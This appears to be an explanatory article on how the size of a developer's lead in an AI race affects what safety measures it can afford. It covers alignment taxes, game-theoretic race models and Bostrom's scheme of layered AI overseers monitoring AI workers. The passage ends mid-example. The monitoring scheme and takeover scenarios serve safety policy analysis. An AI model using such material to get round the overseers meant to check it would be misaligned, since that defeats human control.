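# Affording AI safety measures in a close race and with a large lead

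## What a lead is and what safety can cost

An AI race is a competition between companies or states to be the first to build advanced artificial intelligence. The encyclopedia of the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, describes it as a technology race in which the winner gets all or most of the benefits. Testing a system takes weeks or months, and safeguards may make it slower, more expensive to run or more likely to refuse users' requests. A developer can therefore improve its chances of winning by relaxing its precautions, and the size of the prize gives it a strong incentive to do so.

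A developer with a large lead can take safety precautions that would make it lose a close race. Suppose a developer wants four more months to test its new system. If its nearest rival is one month behind, the rival finishes first, perhaps with a less carefully tested system. If the rival is a year behind, the developer can run its tests and still finish first.

The *leader*, or frontrunner, is the developer with the most capable system, and a *follower* is a developer behind it that could still catch up. The *lead* is the calendar time the nearest follower needs to reach the leader's present capability. A *safety handicap* is a competitive disadvantage, in time or performance, that a developer accepts for the sake of safety. A *close race* is one in which the leader would lose first place by accepting even a modest delay. Whether a lead is long enough depends on the precaution. A one-month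 lead is more than enough for an extra week of testing but far too short for a six-month pause.

### Where the claim comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the claim in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI that greatly outperforms humans in nearly every field, while discussing an elaborate control scheme. In this scheme, AI overseers watch AI workers, further overseers watch the first ones, and so on upwards, with each layer half the size of the one below. However many layers the developer adds, the overseers at most double the computing bill, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never exceeds 1. Bostrom thought that a doubling would matter a great deal in a competitive market but looked affordable for a project without strong immediate competition. He added that the time needed to build and test the overseers could be prohibitive for a project in a close technology race.

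Parts of the argument are older. Carl Shulman (2011), following the philosopher David Chalmers, wrote that humanity might choose to slow and manage the development of advanced AI to reduce risk. But he added that a lead in AI might bring overwhelming military advantage, and an arms race would then work against such restraint. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a formal model of such a race. There may well be earlier statements of these ideas.

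The word "handicap" comes from a later article, Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), which considers what happens if developers publish their code and ideas freely. Bostrom worried that this would tighten the race, and a tight race would take two options away from the leader. The first is pausing. If a control method needs six months of work that can only start once the rest of the system is finished, a team that does this work may lose its lead to a less careful one. The second is using what Bostrom called "performance-handicapping safety", safeguards that make the system less effective. His example is a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. With a sizeable lead in technology or computing power, the frontrunner might have enough slack to use such a system anyway, perhaps only until researchers found a safeguard without the drawback.

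The later essay *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* similarly describes a project with a large lead as secure enough in its position to spend resources on safety. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, uses "burning a lead" to mean that a developer slows down alone, without falling behind, and puts the time into safety. He distinguishes this from dropping out of the race, where a developer slows down or stops even though others will overtake it. Burning a lead is attractive because it needs nobody else's agreement, but the developer has only as much time as its lead provides. Carlsmith notes that this may not be much if everyone is racing to gain a lead that they can later burn.

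A leader with enough time for safety measures may still not take them, though it has a selfish reason to. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on collaboration, points out that if precautions did nothing for the developer taking them, nobody would take any, with or without competitors. The winner takes them because a disaster would leave it with nothing to enjoy. The leader also has to know that it is ahead, because if it overestimates its rivals, it will race when it doesn't need to. Bostrom's historical example is the atomic bomb, which the Allies would probably have built more slowly if they hadn't wrongly believed that Germany might be close to building one.

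### The lead in months and the gap in capability

A lead here means a length of time. People also use the word for the *capability gap*, which is how much better the leader's system is than the follower's at a given moment. The two can change quite differently.

Suppose two developers follow the same path six months apart, and capability on some agreed scale doubles every six months. The leader's system is then twice as capable as the follower's. Now suppose the leader speeds up, so that its capability doubles every three months, and the follower speeds up in the same way six months later. Six months after the leader speeds up, its system is four times as capable as the follower's. The capability gap has widened, but the lead is still six months, because the follower needs that long to reach the leader's current level.

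If the leader's capability at time *t* is *C(t)* and the follower repeats the same path *L* months later, the follower's capability is *C(t − L)*. The capability gap is roughly *L* times the current rate of progress, so it grows whenever progress accelerates, even if *L* stays the same.

Bostrom's book gives a more dramatic example. Suppose a project needs nine months to take its AI from human level to a "crossover point", after which the AI contributes more to its own improvement than everybody else does, and only three more months to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead finishes in month 12, and its follower reaches the crossover point in month 15. Bostrom thinks the leader could by then be far enough ahead to disable its competitors for good. The follower is never more than six months behind, but the gap in capability widens once the leader passes the crossover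 point. Bostrom compares this to two cyclists on a steep hill, who move further apart when the one in front passes the top and starts rolling down.

Whether the leader has time for safety measures depends on its lead, which is how long the follower would need to catch up. A four-month testing program takes the same time whether the field is moving quickly or slowly, and the leader can complete it and stay ahead if the follower needs more than four months to catch up. The gap in capability matters for a different problem, which is what each side could do to the other with its current systems.

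The time since the leader passed the follower's present level is easy to look up, but it equals the lead only if the follower makes the same progress at the same speed. If the leader passed that level six months ago but the follower now moves twice as fast as the leader did then, the lead is three months.

### Three forms of cost

Researchers often call the cost of safety the "alignment tax", where alignment means making an AI system do what its designers intend. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, defines it as the extra cost of an aligned system compared with an unaligned one. The entry warns that the word "tax" can mislead, because the cost may be developers' time, computing power or lost performance as well as money.

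Two essays classify the disadvantages of safety measures in similar ways. Kokotajlo's *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020) asks whether a system can compete on performance, cost and date. Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (about 2022) separates lost performance, development expense and delayed release. A leader needs to convert each of these into months, because its lead is measured in months. The three cases below cover most of the ways this can happen, for a developer with a six-month lead.

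**A one-off delay** shortens the lead by its own length. If the developer stops for four months to test its system while the follower carries on, a six-month lead shrinks to two. Bostrom's six months of control work would use up all of it. Such delays can shrink with practice. Leike recalled that going through the steps to align GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about nine months the first time. He said the team could later produce a pretty good model within three months because it could reuse data and code.

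**A slowdown** shrinks a lead gradually. A developer that moves researchers and computers from capability work to safety work may advance 25% more slowly than its follower, and so lose a quarter of a month of its lead each month. Half of the six-month lead is gone after a year, and the follower catches up after 6/0.25 = 24 months. A slowdown shrinks the lead far less than a four-month pause at first, but more if the race goes on long enough.

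**A permanent penalty** is an intermediate case between these. Suppose a safeguard makes every system the developer builds perform like one from four months earlier. The effective lead immediately drops by four months, to two, and keeping the safeguard in place doesn't reduce it further, however long the race lasts.

The penalty for a real safeguard is usually a ratio rather than a number of months. The safe system might run half as fast, or need twice the computing power for the same result. The resulting delay depends on the pace of progress. If speed doubles every six months, a safeguard that halves it sets the developer back six months. If speed doubles every three months, the same safeguard sets the developer back three. Bostrom's safe AI that runs a hundred times slower is between six and seven doublings behind, which is about 40 months of progress at the slower pace and 20 at the faster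 one. Both delays are longer than a six-month lead could cover. Faster progress therefore shortens the delay from a fixed ratio, for the same reason that it makes a fixed lead in months equal to a wider gap in capability.

This holds only as long as the handicapped system does not help build its successor. Once a developer relies on its own AI for research, a safeguard that slows the AI also slows the research, so the permanent penalty becomes a slowdown that accumulates.

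Leike proposed measuring lost performance by the extra computing power, or tax, that an aligned model needs to match the unaligned one. If the model always has to produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. For a model that has to produce four answers on a tenth of its tasks, Leike put the tax at 40%, but his definition counts only the three additional answers, which makes it 30%.

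Which of these disadvantages matters most depends on what the developers are competing for. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, an AI system that reaches a certain level improves so rapidly that its owner gains control over the future. The outcome then depends almost entirely on timing, and a project whose system is twice as capable and half the price still loses if it arrives 100 days late. In another scenario, AI spreads through the economy over decades, so success depends on performance and price and hardly at all on the arrival date. A lead of a few months then does little to offset a permanent disadvantage in performance or price.

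Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in the market for AI products, since customers can switch easily between language models. He gave the example of DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with more conservative safeguards than its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption. He called this a correlation, because the products also differed in other ways.

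### The largest slowdown a leader can afford

A leading developer can pause and stay ahead if the pause is shorter than its lead. How much it can slow down and stay ahead also depends on how long the race has left to run. The calculation below follows from the definitions above and is not a published result.

Let *L* be the lead in months, and let *M* be the number of months that the leader would need to reach the goal at full speed. The follower needs *M* + *L* months. If the leader works slower by a fraction *s*, it needs *M*/(1 − *s*) months. It arrives first if

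*M*/(1 − *s*) < *M* + *L*,

which rearranges to

*s* < *L*/(*M* + *L*).

A developer with twelve months of work left and a six-month lead could give just under 6/18, or 33%, of its effort to safety and still finish first. With a one-month lead, the limit is 1/13, or about 8%. At exactly these fractions, the developer and its rival would finish at the same time.

| Lead | 6 months of work left | 12 months left | 24 months left |
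|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 14% | 8% | 4% |
| 3 months | 33% | 20% | 11% |
| 6 months | 50% | 33% | 20% |
| 12 months | 67% | 50% | 33% |

The table also shows that the same lead supports a heavier slowdown when the goal is near. A leader that expects safety work to matter most in the final stretch therefore has a reason to save its lead until then. The total delay in calendar months must still be less than *L*, whether the developer spreads it over six months or two years. Pauses and slowdowns both use up the lead, so a developer with a six-month lead that has already paused for two months has to keep any slowdown over the next twelve months of work below 25% (4/16).

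The formula makes three assumptions, all of which favor the leader. First, it assumes that the follower keeps its current speed. If the follower works 20% faster instead, the limit for a developer with a six-month lead and twelve months to go falls from 33% to 20%, and a developer with a one-month lead loses even at full speed. Second, it assumes that the follower copies nothing. Any idea or code that reaches the follower from the leader shortens the follower's path, and so shortens *L*. Third, it assumes a single finish line. Companies that sell AI systems face a new one with every major release, so a leader that cares about each release has to stay ahead throughout and can't use up its whole lead before the first.

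Nobody knows *M* either. Suppose a leader with a six-month lead expects 12 more months of work at full speed and slows down by just under a third. If that estimate is right, it finishes just ahead of the follower. If the work turns out to need 24 months at full speed, it finishes almost six months behind.

### Safety measures that need no lead

Some safety measures put a developer at no competitive disadvantage, so it can take them even in the closest race. At one end of the scale is what LessWrong calls "No Tax", in which aligning a system doesn't reduce its performance and nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one.

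Some measures even improve the product. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, to follow users' instructions with the help of human feedback. The training somewhat worsened its results on standard tests of question answering and translation, but the developers reversed most of these losses by mixing some of the original training text back in. Leike reports that in human evaluations people significantly preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. He guessed that the whole effort cost roughly 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop, and most of this does not rise with the size of the model. These figures are several years old and come from a technique that was also commercially useful, so they are weak evidence of what precautions that customers never notice would cost.

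Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, built a wider objection on this kind of case. In his comments in *Superintelligence 28*, he doubted that safety and capability really conflict. He suggested that customers may reward careful companies, and that safety and capability may even reinforce each other if AI systems come to work alongside people for long periods. One reader replied that this hardly affects where effort should go, because measures that benefit developers will happen anyway and the problem is the rest. The reply is sound where leads are concerned. A developer needs a smaller lead when fewer safety measures slow it down, but the lead must still be large enough to cover the delay from those that do.

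Even an expensive safety measure can add little to a project's total cost if it applies to only a small part of the work. Leike considers AI systems that do alignment research for their developer. These do not compete for customers, so it matters less if they are inefficient. If the research would cost 1% of the budget for a new model, and safeguards add 1,000% to that cost, the total is 11% of the budget. A wealthy project can also save time by building its safeguards alongside the system instead of after it, as Bostrom suggested for his layers of overseers.

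A developer also needs no lead if its competitors bear the same cost. Bostrom made this exception for a different kind of cost, that of treating digital minds decently. The workers and overseers in his control scheme might be digital copies of human minds, and decent treatment would include time for rest and the option to withdraw. He wrote that a developer in a highly competitive situation might be unable to afford this unless it could be sure that its competitors would bear the same cost. The same reasoning applies to safety measures: if leader and follower both stop for four months, the lead does not change.

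Safety measures that are free now may not remain so. Leike expected the familiar techniques to stop working at some point for more capable models. People would struggle to judge these models' work, so developers would need other AI systems to help evaluate it. Developers were still building the infrastructure for this when he wrote.

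## How the size of the lead sets the leader's safety level

How much of its lead a leader can give up for safety also depends on how much risk the follower would take to win. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), which the journal *AI & Society* published in 2016.

In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. For example, a team with a capability of 1.2 and a safety level of 0.5 scores 0.7 and beats a team with 0.9 and 0.3, which scores 0.6. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster, so the chance of disaster in this example is 50%.

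Each team values a successful AI of its own at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival builds a successful AI, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its *enmity* towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 values a rival's success as much as its own, while one with an enmity of 1 considers it as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium of this race, which is a set of choices where no team could do better by changing only its own. They suggested that real teams might reach it gradually, with each team lowering its safety level slightly in response to the others.

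### When everyone knows who is ahead

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and let *D* be the capability gap between the leader and the nearest follower. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the follower can only win by going below *s* − *D*. Overtaking the leader is therefore worth just under *s* − *D* to the follower, because that is its probability of building a successful AI. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), the probability that the leader succeeds times the value of that success to the follower. The follower is indifferent when

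*s* − *D* = *s*(1 − *e*),

which simplifies to

*s* = *D*/*e*.

The leader chooses exactly this level because it is the safest one at which the follower would not gain by overtaking it. Being less careful would add to the risk of disaster without helping the leader win. Once *D* is as large as *e*, the leader can choose complete safety.

With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader's safety level rises to 0.6. The follower could then overtake by cutting its own safety to 0.3, but this would be worth 0.3 to it, the same as letting the leader win (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3). These risks are not forecasts, since they are high partly because the model assumes that a winner with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster.

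The model doesn't measure time, but the gap can be converted into a lead in months. If complete safety takes ten months longer than no safety, a gap of 0.3 is a three-month lead. At an enmity of 1, the follower takes no precautions and the leader spends exactly its three-month lead on safety. At an enmity of 0.5, the follower also has something to lose from a disaster, so it spends three months on safety. The leader then spends six months on safety, twice its lead, and still wins.

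### When teams are unsure who is ahead

A leader can follow this rule only if it knows the gap. Armstrong and colleagues modeled what happens when it doesn't by giving each team a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ* (mu). When *μ* is high, capability differences matter a lot compared with what a team can gain by cutting safety.

In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to this when they wrote. Organizations knew their own resources, but not how hard advanced AI would be to build or which approach would work.

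In this case all *n* teams choose the same safety level. If one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. But the team would have won one race in *n* anyway, and in those races it is now slightly more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

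*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

up to a maximum of 1.

Now suppose each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. Its safety level is then

*s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1),

again up to a maximum of 1. For two teams with an enmity of 1, this is half the team's own capability. A team with a capability of 1.5 chooses a safety level of 0.75 whether its rival is at 1.4 or 0.1. In both of these cases the actual lead has no effect on the leader's safety, because the leader cannot see it.

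The table shows the average risk of disaster at an enmity of 1, using the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *μ* = 1 | 2 teams, *μ* = 2 | 5 teams, *μ* = 1 | 5 teams, *μ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 33% | 83% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

In every column, safety is highest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak will rarely win, so it has little to lose by cutting its safety, and stronger teams have to take this into account. Even a team that knows it has the highest possible capability chooses no more safety than it would without any of this knowledge.

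### Why public knowledge can raise the risk

When both teams' capabilities are public knowledge, a leader that is far ahead can choose a higher safety level. For example, suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and the leader has a capability of 1.5. If the leader knows only its own capability, its safety level is 0.75. If it learns that the follower's capability is 0.4, the gap is 1.1 and it can choose complete safety. But its safety level drops to 0.1 if it learns that the follower's capability is 1.4, because the gap is then 0.1.

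These gains and losses would cancel out on average if safety had no upper limit. In a two-team race, the gap is equally likely to be anything from zero to the leader's full capability, so it averages half that capability. This is also the safety level the leader would choose if it knew only its own capability. At *μ* = 1 the gains and losses cancel exactly, and the risk is 67% whether or not capabilities are public. At *μ* = 2, some leaders are ahead by more than 1. A lead of 1 is already enough for them to choose complete safety, so anything beyond that can't make them safer, while leaders in close races still cut safety just as much. Public knowledge therefore raises the average risk from 33% to 42%.

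As *μ* grows further, public knowledge becomes riskier relative to private knowledge. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low, and it can then win only if every other team is weak too. The probability of this falls in proportion to 1/*μ*ⁿ. With public knowledge, the winner takes risks whenever the second team is close behind, and that probability falls only in proportion to 1/*μ*.

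Lower enmity can make public knowledge of capabilities safer than private knowledge. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and *μ* = 1, the risk is 42% with public knowledge and 56% if each team knows only its own capability. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level of a leader that can see its lead is small, but raises that of a leader that knows only its own capability by just a third. At *μ* = 2, public knowledge is again slightly more dangerous, with a risk of 23% compared to 19%.

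Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommended encouraging teams to share information about their capabilities when both *μ* and enmity are low, and to keep it private when either is higher. They acknowledged that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust each other and reach agreements.

### More competitors

More teams usually make the race closer. When capabilities are public, the average gap between the best two of *n* teams is *μ*/(*n* + 1). With *μ* = 1, the gap is a third for two teams and a sixth for five, so the average risk at an enmity of 1 rises from 67% to 83%. However, adding teams doesn't change the lead if they are all behind the team in second place.

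More teams mean more risk, with one exception. Extra teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. At an enmity of 0.5 and *μ* = 4, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five, because only weak teams take risks under these conditions and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

In newer economic models, competition also increases risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its limited resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it does.

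They also found that above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe caused by a rival would hurt a firm even if it had left the race, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

Giving every firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but the effect on safety depends on how many firms are competing. If there are few, they may use some of the extra resources to make AGI safer. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. A leader may therefore become more careful when it gets more money or computing power, even if its rivals get the same amount and its lead doesn't grow. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues see this as a reason to consider mergers,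 publicly funded projects that put safety first, and ways for firms to make binding commitments. If one firm can convincingly commit to going slower, its rivals should respond by slowing down too.

The economist Li Gan reached a similar conclusion about the number of competitors in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). In Gan's model, the more rivals an AI company has, the larger the reduction in risk it requires before it accepts another month of delay. Gan assumed that adding companies doesn't in itself change the total danger when they all devote the same share of their computing power to research.

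Gan also described a case in which having no lead is safe. If every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead by working faster, so they would all slow down to the pace they would have chosen together. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, two equally capable teams take no precautions, because even the smallest cut in safety wins the race. A close race is dangerous because a developer can win it by taking fewer precautions. Gan's case is an ideal, because real developers publish with a delay and keep some of their research secret.

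### When the leader can still lose

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that the team with the highest score always wins, however narrow the margin. But a slightly weaker team sometimes gets lucky and makes the decisive discovery first. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) added this kind of uncertainty to the model for a race between two states.

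In their version, a higher score only makes victory more likely. If the leader's score is higher by *k*, its chance of winning is

1/(1 + *e*^(−*mk*)),

where *e* is not enmity but the mathematical constant 2.718, and *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race. At *m* = 0 the winner is random. At *m* = 5 a score advantage of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning, and at *m* = 20 it gives 88%. As *m* grows without limit, the model becomes the original one, in which the highest score is certain to win.

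The table below compares the original model with a race of decisiveness 5, at an enmity of 1 and with public capabilities. The figures for decisiveness 5 were calculated from the equations of Emery-Xu and colleagues, who did not publish these results themselves.

| Capability gap | Leader's safety, certain winner | Leader's safety, *m* = 5 | Leader's chance of winning, *m* = 5 | Disaster risk, certain winner | Disaster risk, *m* = 5 |
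|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 50% | 100% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 62% | 70% | 55% |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 71% | 40% | 42% |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 80% | 0% | 17% |

Luck makes a close race safer because cutting corners no longer guarantees victory, so even two equally capable rivals take some precautions. But luck also makes a large lead less useful. With a gap of 1.0, the leader is almost completely safe, but it loses one race in five to a follower whose safety level is only 0.25. With or without luck, a larger lead reduces the risk, but the risk falls much more slowly when the outcome is uncertain.

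Emery-Xu and colleagues found that greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous. Decisiveness also determines whether public knowledge of capabilities makes the race safer. At an enmity of 0.9 and *μ* = 1.44, the original model gives a risk of about 49% whether capabilities are public or each team knows only its own. In their simulations with the same numbers, public knowledge was safer when decisiveness (*m*) was below about 6 and more dangerous above that. In a very uncertain race, a team that knows it is far behind has little reason to cut corners, and a team with a narrow lead also gains less by doing so. The warning about public knowledge in *Racing to the Precipice* therefore applies mainly to races in which a small advantage settles the outcome, perhaps because the technology is well understood or nearly finished.

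They illustrated their results with two historical examples. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and would have hundreds of them as early as 1959. The United States hurried to catch up, and by the time it discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. They used the atomic bomb to illustrate growing decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries still published important results. By 1942, the Americans and British were much more confident that a bomb would work, and the United States greatly increased its spending.

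These examples are weak evidence for the model. The missile count shows how quickly the United States armed itself, not how many safety measures it skipped. The United States had also entered the war by 1942, which would have been reason enough to hurry.

Gan's model also includes luck, and it measures the lead in months. In his main scenario, each month of head start multiplies a company's odds of winning the commercial prize by about 1.08. If three companies compete and one is six months ahead of the other two, its chance of winning is 44% instead of 33%. Gan chose this multiplier so that the companies in his scenario would spend half their computing power on research; he did not estimate it from real markets.

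### Changing the other assumptions

In *Racing to the Precipice*, each unit of safety reduces capability by exactly one unit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes a trade-off between safety and speed, but nobody has shown that it is one for one.

If complete safety requires giving up *k* units of capability instead of one, the leader's safety level becomes *D*/(*ke*). Halving *k* therefore has the same effect as doubling the gap.

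Each increase in safety may also take more capability than the last, because a developer can start with the precautions that take the least. Suppose a safety level of *s* requires giving up *s*² units of capability. At an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is then the square root of the gap. A gap of 0.1 allows a safety level of 0.32, compared with 0.1 under a one-for-one trade-off, so even a small lead allows many of the easy precautions. Going from 0.9 to complete safety is much harder, as it requires the gap to grow from 0.81 to 1. Emery-Xu and colleagues also kept the one-for-one trade-off, along with fixed budgets and safety research whose results are known in advance. They thought that uncertainty about those results would make cautious states invest less in safety.

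The model assumes that all teams feel the same enmity. If their enmity differs, the *e* in *D*/*e* is the follower's, because the leader's safety level depends on whether the follower wants to overtake it. Becoming friendlier towards its rival doesn't let the leader raise its safety level unless the rival becomes friendlier too. With several followers, the nearest one may not be the one that limits the leader's safety level. For example, a follower 0.3 behind with an enmity of 0.5 allows a safety level of 0.6, but one 0.4 behind with an enmity of 1 allows only 0.4.

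A disaster may also harm the developers less than the model assumes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the model gives every team a payoff of 0 after a disaster. Many of the harms that AI might cause would fall on other people, which gives companies less reason to prevent them. Suppose each team's payoff after a disaster is 0.25 instead. With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level falls from 0.6 to 0.45, because the follower has less to fear from a reckless attempt to overtake.

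One side's carelessness can make the other side less careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggested that autocracies might care less than democracies about the damage from a disaster. In their model, a democracy takes fewer precautions when it races against an autocracy than when it races against another democracy.

They also considered races in which the losing side can cause a disaster, for example by testing a dangerous prototype. The leader's precautions then protect it less, because its safety also depends on its rival's precautions. Each side has a reason to leave precautions to the other, and the overall risk rises. This makes a lead less valuable, even if the leader is certain to win.

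Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that an advantage to releasing first can lead companies to release prematurely, but that companies may also hold back to learn from a rival's experience. A leading developer that hopes to learn from a rival might welcome a delay and give up its lead.

Finally, each team in *Racing to the Precipice* chooses its safety level only once. A real leader can slow down, watch its rivals and speed up again if they get too close. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this by letting two firms choose their speed at every moment. Capabilities are also fixed in *Racing to the Precipice*, so a leader can't build up a lead by moving fast early and then use it to be safer later.

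## How followers respond to a leader

A follower can respond to a leader by giving up, keeping pace or cutting safety measures to catch up. This choice matters little in *Racing to the Precipice* when capabilities are public, because a leader that sets its safety level at *s* = *D*/*e* gives the follower no reason to overtake it, and only the winner's system can cause a disaster. But a real follower may deploy a system it doesn't yet understand before the leader finishes, and that system can cause a disaster even though the follower is behind.

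### Giving up

Economists have studied followers in models of patent races, where companies pay for research and the first to make an invention gets the patent. Fudenberg and colleagues (1983) and Harris and Vickers (1987) are standard references for the finding that a large gap discourages the follower.

Suppose a patent is worth $100 million and a follower has to spend another $20 million to stay in the race. If the follower has an even chance of winning, it can expect $50 million, so it carries on. If it is so far behind that its chance is one in ten, it can expect only $10 million and is better off quitting. The leader can then slow down, but if it slows so much that the follower's chance recovers to one in four, the follower can expect $25 million and has a reason to return.

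Emery-Xu and colleagues note that a state that learns it is far behind may likewise concede the race to its rival, which lowers the risk of disaster.

In many of these studies, the harm from a patent race is wasted money, because the losers pay for research that earns them nothing. The companies choose how much to spend, and none can win by releasing a dangerous invention early, although an AI developer might be able to.

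### Deploying before the technology is safe

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a technical report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) modeled a race in which the follower has this option. Two states want the same technology, such as an AI weapon, and the first to deploy it successfully gains a decisive military or political advantage.

Each of the two states has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and can see the other's level. In every round, each state either waits or deploys the technology. It can deploy *fully*, using the most capable version it can build, or *partly*, using a weaker version that it understands better. If the race is still undecided at the end of the round, each state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up a level.

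| Knowledge level | Deploying partly | Deploying fully |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not possible | Weak version, higher risk |
| 2 | Weak version, lower risk | Strong version, higher risk |
| 3 | Not needed | Works with certainty, no risk |

A deployment below level 3 can win the race, cause a disaster, or fail harmlessly and let the race continue. If both states deploy in the same round, the state with the more capable version goes first, and the other goes only if that attempt fails harmlessly. If the versions are equally capable, the order is random.

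The winner gets 0, the loser gets −*e*, and both get −1 after a disaster. These are the payoffs in *Racing to the Precipice* with 1 subtracted from each. But enmity, *e*, must now be below 1, so both states would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster. If neither state ever deploys anything, each suffers a loss smaller than *e*.

A state can avoid all risk by waiting until it reaches level 3, but its rival might win in the meantime.

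### When the gamble pays

Consider a follower at level 1 that is sure to lose unless it deploys now, and that has time for only one attempt. Let *w* be the chance that the attempt wins the race and *d* the chance that it causes a disaster. Holding back gives the follower −*e*. Deploying gives it 0 if it wins, −1 if there is a disaster and −*e* if nothing happens, because the leader then wins after all. The follower does better by deploying if

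−*d* − *e*(1 − *w* − *d*) > −*e*,

which simplifies to

*e* > *d*/(*w* + *d*).

| Chance of winning | Chance of disaster | Enmity above which the gamble pays |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 0.25 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.50 |
| 2% | 10% | 0.83 |

A follower with a 30% chance of winning will therefore gamble even against a rival it only mildly dislikes. One with a 2% chance will usually give up, unless it thinks losing is almost as bad as a disaster.

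Stafford and colleagues solved a longer version of this problem, in which the follower can try repeatedly and might also catch up by waiting. Enmity and the strength of the follower's technology still determine what the follower does. They compare the follower to a runner near the end of a race, who is most tempted to cheat when slightly behind and able to win only by taking a shortcut. A runner far behind accepts defeat, and one level with the leader has little reason to risk being caught cheating. To illustrate enmity, they suggest that Britain would be unlikely to cut corners to get a new weapon before the United States, while Russia might.

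### When a close race is safer

A follower that catches up from level 1 to level 2 can use the same weak version at a lower risk and has a better chance of winning if it waits. Both changes make it more careful. But if it was already holding back at level 1, catching up makes the race more dangerous, because two states might now deploy.

Stafford and colleagues illustrate this with a race in which full deployment has an 11% risk of disaster and partial deployment has a 1% risk. Each state has a 1% chance of moving up a level per round. The figures below follow from their model's equations and assume each of the follower's attempts has a 3% chance of winning. "Clear leader" means one state is at level 2 and the other at level 1, and "tied" means both are at level 2.

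| Enmity | What the follower does at level 1 | Disaster risk with a clear leader | Disaster risk when tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Waits | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | Waits | 7% | 7% |
| 0.95 | Deploys | 41% | 7% |

At an enmity of 0.95, the follower deploys even though each attempt is almost four times as likely to cause a disaster as to win. If it catches up, the risk of disaster falls from 41% to 7%. At an enmity of 0.5, the follower holds back, and a tie is less than 0.1 percentage points riskier than a lead. At 0.1, both states wait until one of them has mastered the technology.

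The result depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that a weak version settles the race, either by winning it or by causing a disaster. In this example that chance is 14%, so the product is 0.014, 0.07 or 0.133 for enmity of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.95. Nobody deploys early if the product is no more than twice the risk of partial deployment, here 0.02. Above that, a tie is more dangerous than a clear lead. Once the product reaches a second threshold, the follower starts to gamble and a clear lead becomes more dangerous than a tie.

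Stafford and colleagues proved this for races with a low risk from partial deployment, an intermediate risk from full deployment, and progress that is either slow enough or fast enough. Their computer calculations gave a similar pattern for many other values. Their results are all best cases, because a race can have several equilibria and they always picked the one with the lowest risk of disaster.

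### When a close race is more dangerous

Their other example is a race with an enmity of only 0.3. A weak version settles the outcome half the time and a strong one 95% of the time. Partial deployment has a 5% risk of disaster, and each state has a 25% chance per round of moving up a level.

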